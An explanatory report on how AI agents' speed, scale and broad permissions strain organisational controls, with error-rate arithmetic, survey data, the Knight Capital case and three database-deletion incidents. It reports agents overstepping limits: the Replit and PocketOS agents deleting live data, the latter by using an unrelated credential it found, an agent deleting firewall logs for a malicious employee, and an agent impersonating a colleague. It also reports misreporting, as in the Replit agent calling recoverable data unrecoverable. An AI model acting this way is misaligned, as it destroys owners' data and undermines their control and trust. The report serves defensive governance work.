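# How the speed and scale of AI agents strain safety, security and privacy controls

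## What AI agents do, and how much they do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools. A system that looks up a customer's order, refunds the money and emails the customer is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to claim a refund is not. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it read files, query databases, send messages, run code or control a web browser. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that such systems can work toward loosely specified goals, make long plans and run without continuous human intervention.

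Most of what can go wrong with AI agents already happens with people. Employees with too much access delete the wrong records, leak data, follow forged instructions and send messages they should not. Organisations designed their controls for people, who take a limited number of consequential actions in a working day. An agent can act faster, run in many copies and continue overnight. Whether existing controls are still adequate depends on how agents work and how much they do.

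### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. An AI agent handles the shop's support inbox.

The model at the centre of the agent works in a loop. It reads everything it has so far: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, and a list of tools with a short description of each. It then writes out a request that names one tool and the details to go with it. Ordinary software around the model sends the request and puts the answer back in front of the model, which reads it and picks the next step. Each of these requests is a tool call, and the tool call is the natural unit for counting what agents do. For the kettle, the calls might run like this:

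| Call | Request | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket system: open the message | Complaint, order number, photo | Reads |
| 2 | Order database: fetch the order | Kettle, 45 euros, delivered six days ago | Reads |
| 3 | Policy folder: fetch the refund rules | Full refund for damage within 30 days | Reads |
| 4 | Customer record: list earlier refunds | None | Reads |
| 5 | Payment system: refund 45 euros | Paid, with a reference number | Changes |
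| 6 | Email: send a confirmation | Sent | Changes |
| 7 | Ticket system: close the ticket | Closed | Changes |

A call to any protected system carries a credential, which is a key, password or token that proves who is calling and what permissions the caller has. A permission is the right to perform a given kind of action on a given resource, such as reading orders or issuing refunds. The payment system in call 5 checks the credential and the amount. It doesn't receive the photo or the refund rules, so it can't distinguish a refund based on a misread message from a justified one.

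The agencies describe a scenario similar to this shop's. A support agent keeps relying on access decisions made when it started up. An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on and from there reaches account functions, then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The shop can put an approval gate before call 5. An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person or an automatic check allows it. The shop might let refunds under 50 euros through and hold larger ones for a supervisor, in which case no person would review the kettle refund.

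Suppose the photo shows a crushed box, and the shop wants to know whether the courier is to blame. The agent can give that question to a subagent, an agent started by another agent to do part of its task. The subagent gets its own instructions and its own access, here to the courier's tracking system. It runs through the same loop and returns a sentence or two. The first agent may read only that conclusion, not the calls behind it. If a bad batch of kettles brings in three hundred complaints overnight, one agent could start three hundred subagents, one per ticket, without a person choosing that number.

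### Tools that read and tools that change things

A mistaken look-up in calls 1 to 4 may expose data but doesn't change the shop's records or bank balance, whereas a mistake in call 5 costs money. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) set out to measure how agents' tools divide between those that only look things up and those that make changes. Stein, who works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering agents one or more tools.

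Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with at least one star (a user's bookmark) and the words "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or readme file. Stein then added entries from Smithery, a registry of such servers, and two popular lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and servers without stars, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept only servers that clearly defined their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

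The same model then sorted each tool into one of three classes. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools by hand. They agreed with the model 81% of the time.

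Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, and about half only read data. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools, especially those that control a browser or a whole computer. This matters for control because, as Stein points out, a browser lacks the clear risk profile of a narrow tool. The refund function in call 5 can only issue refunds, but an agent that does the same job through a browser, logged in to the payment company's website, could also change the shop's bank details or export its customer list.

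The trend is based on downloads, which count installations rather than use, and one installation can precede ten calls or ten million. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who installs a twenty-tool package for its search function therefore also adds to the count for any action tools in the package. The data leave out private tools and remotely hosted servers. Downloads are also concentrated in rather few products. Official company servers hold under 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers try out rather than what they run in routine production. A constant labelling error could shift the level of the action share but would hardly produce a 38-point rise, so the upward direction seems reliable.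 The trend is stronger evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents then do.

Most of this activity is still software work, which accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Anthropic's study of its own agents' autonomy found a similar concentration. Business management, finance and customer service, the category that would include the refund agent, accounts for 18% of the tools and 5% of server downloads. But the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, by Stein's count.

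### Three quantities inside "speed and scale"

Suppose fifty copies of the refund agent each make twelve calls a minute, unattended, for an eight-hour night. By morning the shop's systems have received 288,000 calls. The figures are invented, but they show the three quantities that make up "speed and scale": how fast one agent acts, how many agents are running, and how long they run unattended. Multiplying the three gives the total number of actions, and an organisation can change each one separately. They also cause different problems. A supervisor who approves every step cannot keep up with a high rate, while a slow agent left alone for a week may never overload anyone but still do a great deal before anyone notices.

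The best recent data on the second and third come from OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how individual customers, customers in organisations, and OpenAI's own staff used Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. Its authors all work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors. They describe OpenAI as unrepresentative of ordinary workplaces because its staff know the models well and face no limits on use.

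Actions per minute is the quantity with the least evidence. Johnston and colleagues report that 60.3% of Codex turns in the week before 11 June 2026 called at least one external tool, against 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. (A turn is, roughly, one instruction from the user and everything the agent does in response.) The figure shows that agents use tools routinely, but it doesn't give a rate, because a turn with one call counts the same as a turn with four hundred. Stein's data on installations doesn't give a rate either. An organisation that wants one will probably have to calculate it from its own logs.

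Johnston and colleagues measured how many turns each user had running at once in separate threads, counting only overlaps of at least 30 seconds. In that June week, 67.4% of users in organisations never ran two at the same time, and most of the others peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% never ran two at once, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. Supervising a team of agents was therefore still unusual in mid-2026 outside the company that makes the tool. The total number of agents can still grow as more people use them, and the number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June.

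How long agents run is harder to measure. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns in an average day, nearly 88% more than in early April. That is equivalent to just under three agents working around the clock, because the measure adds up overlapping turns. The total therefore reflects both how long turns last and how many there are. It also excludes turns that run as part of a batch script, with no person in the conversation. It would probably exclude a refund agent that starts whenever an email arrives as well, and the length of unattended runs matters most for agents of this kind.

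People are also handing over larger tasks. The share of active individual users who sent Codex at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These estimates come from an automated classifier and a small sample of accounts, and they reflect how long the work would take a person, not an agent. Still, someone who hands over a day's work in one message presumably does not intend to watch each step.

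Practice elsewhere looks more cautious. Stein cites a survey of people who build and deploy agents in which 68% limited how far the agents could go unsupervised, typically to no more than ten steps before a human intervenes. Even that limit would not stop the refund, because the agent needs only seven calls to send the money and close the ticket.

### Who runs agents, and under what controls

National statistics offices measure AI in general much better than they measure agents. In Germany, 37% of firms with ten or more employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, according to the federal statistics office, Destatis (*Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the share at about 35% in June 2026 for businesses of the same size, and only 10% of those users call their use extensive. In the United States,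 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight, according to the Census Bureau paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). None of these figures isolates agents, and the ONS's list of technologies, which runs from language models to robotics, has no entry for them.

*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall. Its 3,500 telephone interviews took place between February and May 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

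In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with more than a billion dollars in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the survey collected 1,719 online responses in May and June, and that the share was far lower within any one department, with IT the highest at 12%. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% of respondents had agents in production, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). Only 20% of the same respondents said they used agents broadly and consistently, and a single agent in one department is enough to count as "in production", so the two surveys may disagree less than they seem to. Most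 likely, agents are now common in large companies, though confined to a few functions, and much rarer in small ones.

Most organisations that use AI still keep people involved. In the DSIT survey, 84% of businesses that used AI reported at least some human input or checking, and 2% reported none. A Eurobarometer poll of small and mid-sized EU firms likewise found that only 2% fully automate decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026).

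Four kinds of control apply to agents, and each is designed partly around the pace at which people work. Content controls govern what an organisation says and publishes, and depend on an editor or moderator being able to read a fair share of it. Safety controls guard against harmful mistakes, and depend on someone noticing an error, such as a wrong refund, before it has been repeated hundreds of times. Security controls, such as permissions, credentials, traffic limits and logs, keep out intruders and limit what insiders can reach. Their settings suit an employee who clicks through one screen at a time and an analyst who reads the alerts later. Privacy controls restrict who may use personal data and for what purpose. They have long been more effective because looking through records is tedious, so a clerk who may open any customer's file will not open all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate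 and its partner agencies warn that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents.

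## How speed and volume turn small error rates into frequent harm

One harmful mistake in 100,000 actions would be a safe record for one clerk. Whether it is safe for an organisation that runs AI agents also depends on how many actions they take and how soon someone stops them once a fault begins. The calculation is simple, but the figures it needs are hard to get.

### Expected harm, and the chance of any harm

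If each action has probability p of doing harm, n actions will include n × p harmful ones on average. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication for language models, with queries in place of actions. A single action is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

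The table sets p at 1 in 100,000 and compares two invented workloads. The fleet of fifty refund agents from the previous section makes ten calls a second in total, and a clerk takes 200 actions in a working day.

| Actions | Expected harmful actions | Chance of at least one | Time for the fleet | Time for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 100 seconds | 5 days |
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 83 minutes | 250 days |
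| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 2 hours 47 minutes | 500 days |
| 288,000 | 2.9 | 94% | 8 hours | 1,440 days |

The clerk and the agents make errors at the same rate, but the clerk may work for years before the first accident, while the shop using the agents should expect about three a night.

If people respond to a better model by using it more, the extra use can offset the drop in its error rate. If p halves and n doubles, n × p is unchanged. The chance of at least one harmful action, which was 39% over 50,000 actions at the old rate, is also 39% over 100,000 actions at the new one. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. If the number of agent actions per user stayed the same, the error rate would have had to fall by more than four fifths to keep the number of errors level.

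Only actions that could cause the harm in question count toward n. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to get a file location from a colleague, Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. In the refund fleet, one call in seven pays out money, so n for wrong payments is about 41,000 a night. Anthropic's study of its own agents' autonomy put the share of irreversible actions at 0.8%. If the same share applied to the refund fleet, n for irreversible actions would be about 2,300 a night.

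The forecast also depends on how harm is defined. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* counts failures in three ways: harmful answers alone, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. Each wider definition can only raise the failure rate, p, and therefore the forecast for the same model at the same volume.

### Measuring a rate that small

Suppose the shop tests its agent 2,000 times and sees no harmful action. If the true rate were 1 in 670, it would still get this result about 5% of the time. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 300,000 tests with no harmful action. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this problem with 2,000 test runs per model.

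Developers can use a small test to estimate risk at a much larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model will answer each test question badly, even if it has not yet done so. They fit a line to the ten riskiest questions on a suitable logarithmic scale, then extend it to estimate the risk of the worst question expected in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts this accurate can help a developer decide whether to look for a fault before release, but they are too coarse for setting an insurance premium.

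Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that with a billion users running agents, a one-in-a-billion failure still happens. To estimate how often such rare failures occur, they alter a model's internal weights so that it fails more often, count the failures, and then correct for how much more likely the alteration made each one. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting they could check best, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as running the unaltered model repeatedly. They tested the method on two models far smaller than those that run today's agents.

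All of these methods estimate p under stated conditions, and p changes when those conditions change. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites published tests of an early version of GPT-4 that had been given other people's email addresses. The model disclosed none of them when simply asked, but it disclosed them 51% of the time when the prompt included one example of such a disclosure, and 84% of the time when it included three. An error rate measured on ordinary customers therefore does not show how often a system will fail under attack.

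Records of real incidents can't show how often agents fail, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records, of which 38% describe failures that actually occurred and the rest describe demonstrations. It warns that this share reflects how people disclose incidents, not how often agents fail.

### When errors come in clusters

The formula for the probability of at least one failure holds only if each action fails independently of the others. The probabilities can differ between actions, and Jones and colleagues account for this by multiplying together a separate 1 − p for each query. Errors that cause further errors are a bigger problem because the failures are then no longer independent.

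If the average rate of harmful actions stays at 1 in 100,000 but they arrive in bursts of 100, a burst begins on average once in ten million actions. Over a night of 50,000 actions, the expected number of harmful actions is still 0.5, but the chance of any harm drops from 39% to about 0.5%. A night with a burst, however, brings 100 harmful actions. Quiet periods also become poor evidence of safety. With independent errors, thirty nights without a harmful action would be practically impossible. With bursts, the shop has an 86% chance of thirty clean nights and may conclude that the agent is safe, yet it has about an 84% chance of at least one burst over a full year.

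Agents' mistakes seem to cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-use and science tasks. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each run, and the researchers had labels for every step in the programming and computer-use tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error.

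Part of that ratio may come from hard tasks, where every step is more likely to fail whether or not one error causes the next. This makes little difference to the shop, since the errors occur together either way. A more serious limit is that these are mistakes in doing a task, most of which harm nobody, so we can't assume the same ratio for harmful actions.

Wang and colleagues studied how errors persist in 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred about a fifth of the way through, and the visible symptom appeared much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The results suggest that an agent left alone will often continue from an error even when the record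 already contains evidence against it. Errors can also cluster across a fleet when many copies run on the same model and misread something in the same way.

### Damage before a stop

Once a fault has begun, the damage is roughly

action rate × (time to notice + time to stop) × loss per action.

At ten actions a second, the refund fleet would take 3,000 actions in five minutes, about 430 of them refunds. If every refund were a wrong payment of 45 euros, the shop would lose about 19,000 euros in that time, and about 1.85 million if nobody noticed until the end of the eight-hour night. A faster off switch would do little to reduce these losses unless someone also noticed the problem sooner.

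The error rate p does not appear in this formula. A more reliable agent starts fewer incidents, but each one can cause just as much harm. The formula also applies only to losses that build up over many actions. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test scored the run as solved, even though the agent had destroyed weeks of computation. A shorter stopping time would not have reduced the loss, because a single action caused all of it.

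### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented case of the damage formula predates AI agents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

Knight's automatic router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for turning on Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and no one checked. When the market opened on 1 August, the missed server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already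 received.

The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $115 per trade and $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

Knight had chances to notice the fault. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying it, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and under the heavy volume it ran late and gave inaccurate figures.

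Stopping took longer still, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off Power Peg there too. This raised the action rate in the formula before the system had been stopped.

The SEC wrote that, without controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

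The comparison with agents has limits. Knight's router was ordinary code, and on the faulty server every order that used the switch went wrong in the same way. A language model's output varies, and an agent sometimes catches its own mistake. Agents are also much slower, so the invented shop needs fifty of them to reach ten calls a second. But their errors can be harder to detect and undo. Comparing the orders leaving Knight's router with those entering it would have caught the fault, but a similar count can't distinguish a justified refund from one based on a misread complaint. Knight could also sell the unwanted shares at a loss, whereas a company can't undo the disclosure when an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger.

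### Is this a new risk?

Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting, which sells services in this area, attributes the excess access to companies copying permissions from one employee to the next and letting people keep old access when they change jobs. It says agents don't create these problems but make it easier to find sensitive files that used to stay buried. A commentary in Fortune (2026) takes the opposing view that governance built for human users can't keep up with agents.

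The strongest argument for a difference in kind is that some controls fail above a certain load. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong, and a reviewer can check 480 a night and catches nine in ten of the wrong ones among those checked. At 400 refunds a night, 4 are wrong and on average 0.4 get through. At 40,000 refunds, 400 are wrong, the reviewer catches about 4, and nearly 396 get through. Volume has risen a hundredfold and uncaught errors almost a thousandfold, although neither the agent nor the reviewer got worse. In a real case, Knight's monitoring tool was accurate enough on a quiet day but late on the day it mattered.

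Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team, for about an hour each in *The Perils of Agency*. They asked the developers which risks worried them, how they ranked those risks and what they did about them. The developers raised ten risks specific to agents, seven of which IBM's existing catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas, fully covered. Nineteen developers raised inaccuracy, the most common concern, which gets worse as errors build up over many steps. Sixteen raised actions that nobody can explain or trace, and 14 raised leaks of personal data or company secrets.

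The atlas did not fully cover three risks: agents breaking their own rules (8 developers), compounding errors (7) and compounding delays (4). The last two come from chaining many steps and components together. By the "at least one" formula, if each of the refund's seven calls had a 1% chance of error, about 7% of refunds would contain at least one error. On rule-breaking, one developer said that "the constraints are not really constraints." Employees break rules too, but developers often write an agent's rules as text in its instructions, which the model may or may not follow.

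The interviews favour the inheritance view on the kinds of harm. They provide little evidence about controls that fail under load, because the researchers did not measure volume or ask at what volume a control stops working. In addition, all the developers came from one company and already had experience with these risks.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues distinguish between a risk and the mechanisms by which it surfaces. Leaked customer data is an old risk, but a review step that works at 400 cases a night and fails at 40,000 is a different mechanism from a careless clerk and needs a different test. In the reviewer example, there was no existing weakness to fix, because the agent needs its permission to pay refunds and the review worked until the volume rose. The harms are mostly old, but an organisation that has fixed every weakness it knew about can still find that a sound control stops working.

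### What volume gives back

High volume also helps developers find and fix errors. The fleet that makes three harmful mistakes a night gives them three cases to learn from, while the clerk's employer waits years for one. Correcting an instruction corrects it for all fifty copies at once, which no training course can do for fifty clerks. Models are also improving, and one of the IBM developers ranked invented tool calls low because the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models".

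Rahman and colleagues used their labelled runs to train a small model, Scout, to find mistakes. When Scout chose the best of several attempts, success on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which cut failures nearly in half. If the number of tasks doubled, however, there would still be slightly more failures than before. The method also needs several complete attempts to choose from, so it suits code that nobody has installed yet but not refunds that have already gone out.

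Learning from mistakes also depends on somebody finding them. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models as judges, and the best located the first mistake in 26.8% of programming runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Knight had 97 emails to learn from. Agents are not guaranteed to behave more uniformly either. Of the 35 IBM developers, 8 complained that they could not reproduce what their agents did, and 15 had restricted their agents' freedom to adapt. When agents do behave alike, they also repeat the same mistake everywhere.

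Whether agents do more or less harm than people depends on how many actions they take as well as how often they err. If a clerk makes a harmful error once in 10,000 actions and an agent once in 100,000, giving the same work to agents cuts harmful errors by 90%. But if the agents take ten times as many actions as the clerk did, they make just as many harmful errors, and the refund fleet takes more than a thousand times as many actions.

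## Permissions and how much damage they allow

An agent's access limits the damage it can do, however many actions it takes. A shop's refund agent can waste money by issuing refunds, but it can't erase the order history unless someone has also given it a way to delete orders. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything a faulty or hijacked agent could damage or disclose. The usual way to keep the blast radius small is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

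### Whose access the agent uses

The quickest way to set up the refund agent is to let it work under an employee's login. It can then open and change whatever that employee can. The payment system records the agent's refunds under the employee's name, so anyone investigating a wrong refund can't tell from the log whether the employee or the agent issued it. Changing the password to cut off the agent also locks out the employee.

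Many companies have several agents share a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. If fifty agents share an account and one issues a refund, the log shows that an agent issued it but not which one. Cancelling the shared key stops all fifty agents and any other program that depends on it, so an administrator who suspects one agent has reason to hesitate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share between agents or never change. Okta, which sells login software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The report says that organisations rely on shared credentials with broad permissions. Fewer than half of the executives could say with confidence where their agents were, what the agents could reach or what they had authority to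 do.

The shop can also give each agent its own identity, with a separate name and key. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends this and says an agent should never inherit a person's permissions. An administrator can then see in the log which agent acted, and can disable one agent while the other forty-nine keep running.

Organisations have to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, because a name in a log doesn't establish that. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of organisations said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, says the business leader who approved the agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. He says the head of security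 should be responsible for what the agent can reach and how quickly someone can stop it.

### How access grows beyond the task

Developers often grant broad access because it is convenient. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Employees also have access they don't need, but most never try to use it, whereas an agent may try any access it has if its first approach to a task fails.

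Permissions also pile up, because adding one fixes an immediate problem and removing one might break something that works. Nandakumara says organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that companies have paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these left working credentials behind. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for agents. An abandoned agent may keep running on its schedule, and another agent may find its credentials.

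A system may also check a permission once and then reuse the answer. Suppose the refund agents get their "allow" decision at midnight, and the shop withdraws the right to pay refunds at 2 a.m. If the payment system keeps using the earlier decision until the agents restart at 8 a.m., the fleet can issue about 31,000 more refunds. A clerk taking 200 actions a day would issue about 20 in the same six hours. Only 34% of the organisations in the EMA survey check an agent's authorisation when it attempts a specific action.

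In the confused deputy problem, someone with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs and the evidence in them. The file system allows this because it checks the agent's permissions, not the employee's, and the deletion is logged as the action of a trusted agent.

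People fall for such requests too, but if fifty clerks all received the same odd request in one evening, they would probably mention it to each other. Fifty copies of an agent each see only their own ticket, and wording that works on one will probably work on many of the rest.

### Three deletions by coding agents

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, whose software builds apps from plain-language descriptions, deleted the live database of an app belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters, but the agent issued destructive commands after its queries came back empty. It then reported that the data was unrecoverable, but SaaStr later recovered it.

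The instructions did not change the agent's permissions. The app used a single database for both testing and live customers, and the agent could delete from it. Within 72 hours Replit announced that it would give each app separate development and live databases and confine the agent to the development one by default. This separation would have protected the live data even if the agent ignored its instructions.

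The software teacher Alexey Grigorev lost a live system on 26 February 2026, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has made in a "state file". After he moved to a new laptop without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to create duplicates. Grigorev asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked it, put the old state file in place and ran the command "terraform destroy".

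With the old file in place, the command deleted the live platform for his courses, including two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's cloud division restored the database 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev couldn't see. He blames himself. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put a new project into the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice. He had also read the agent's message that it was about to run the command, and thought the step was logical.

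Two months later, on 24 April, an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It searched for another, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Crane had created that credential to add and remove web addresses, and didn't know that it could also delete storage. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them.

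In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the credential gave access to the whole account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a credential. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both may be partly right, because the credentials Abdelwahab describes, for an account, a workspace or a project, differ in how much they cover rather than in which operations they allow. Even a project credential created to manage web addresses could therefore presumably have deleted that project's storage.

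Railway later recovered the data. The dashboard that people use already delayed every deletion for 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but the agent directly called Railway's programming interface, which deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

All three agents had valid access, and each owner recovered the data from a copy the agent had not destroyed. Like other incident records, these accounts can't show how often agents destroy data, but they show that written instructions and an owner watching the agent can both fail to stop the same kind of command.

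### Reckoning the blast radius

A rough measure of exposure is

reachable resources × permitted operations × lifetime of the credential.

Suppose the shop keeps its data in 40 database tables, and a program can read, add, change or delete records in each. The comparison table shows an administrator key that lasts a year and a key that lasts ten minutes and can only read one database table.

| | Administrator key | Narrow key |
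|---|---|---|
| Reachable tables | 40 | 1 |
| Permitted operations | 4 | 1 |
| Lifetime in minutes | 525,600 | 10 |
| Product | 84,096,000 | 10 |

The administrator key's score is more than eight million times as high. The loss it could cause is not necessarily greater by the same factor, because deleting a table of test orders matters less than reading one with every customer's address. An organisation can account for this by giving more weight to sensitive tables and irreversible operations. The product is most useful for comparing two ways of giving the same agent access.

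A key's lifetime matters most when someone steals the key or forgets about it. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix, in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. A ten-minute key stolen at the start of such an incident would expire more than 14 hours before the response was complete, while a year-long key would work throughout.

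A short key lifetime offers much less protection against a fast agent that holds the key legitimately. The refund fleet makes 6,000 calls in ten minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took only one call. Only a limit on the resources or operations available to the key would have prevented that deletion. Many systems also renew short-lived keys automatically, so a hijacked agent keeps its access for as long as the renewals continue, although a stolen copy of a key still expires.

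The count of resources an agent can reach should include those it can reach indirectly. The PocketOS agent was nominally working on a test environment, but it could read a file that held a key to everything, so its blast radius was the whole hosting account. Likewise, the count for an agent that can grant permissions should include whatever it could reach by granting itself more. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in a survey Illumio published in October 2026, 26% of respondents were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access unsupervised.

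### Narrowing access, and what it costs

The main burden of **separate identities** is upkeep. Someone has to create each one, record its owner, review its permissions and delete it when the agent is retired. If someone spends ten minutes reviewing each identity every quarter, fifty agents need about 33 hours of reviewing a year. That is manageable, but manual upkeep doesn't work for the three hundred subagents that one agent might start overnight. Software has to issue their identities, withdraw them when the task ends, and ensure that no subagent gets more access than the agent that started it.

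**Short-lived credentials** need a service that continually issues new keys. With ten-minute keys, fifty agents would request 2,400 in an eight-hour night. If the service fails, every agent loses access within ten minutes, and a long job may stop halfway through a change. Railway now offers agents a connection that works with short-lived keys, leaves none on the user's disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent may reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue" goes too far.

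**A policy check on every call** replaces the reused "allow" decision. A program outside the agent checks each call against the current rules before allowing it, so withdrawing a right takes effect immediately. The check can also stop a confused deputy if the call includes the rights of the person who made the request and the check takes them into account. If a check takes 50 milliseconds, it adds about a third of a second to a refund of seven calls, which no customer will notice. But the fleet needs 288,000 checks a night, and the shop has to decide in advance whether agents should stop or continue unchecked when the checking program fails.

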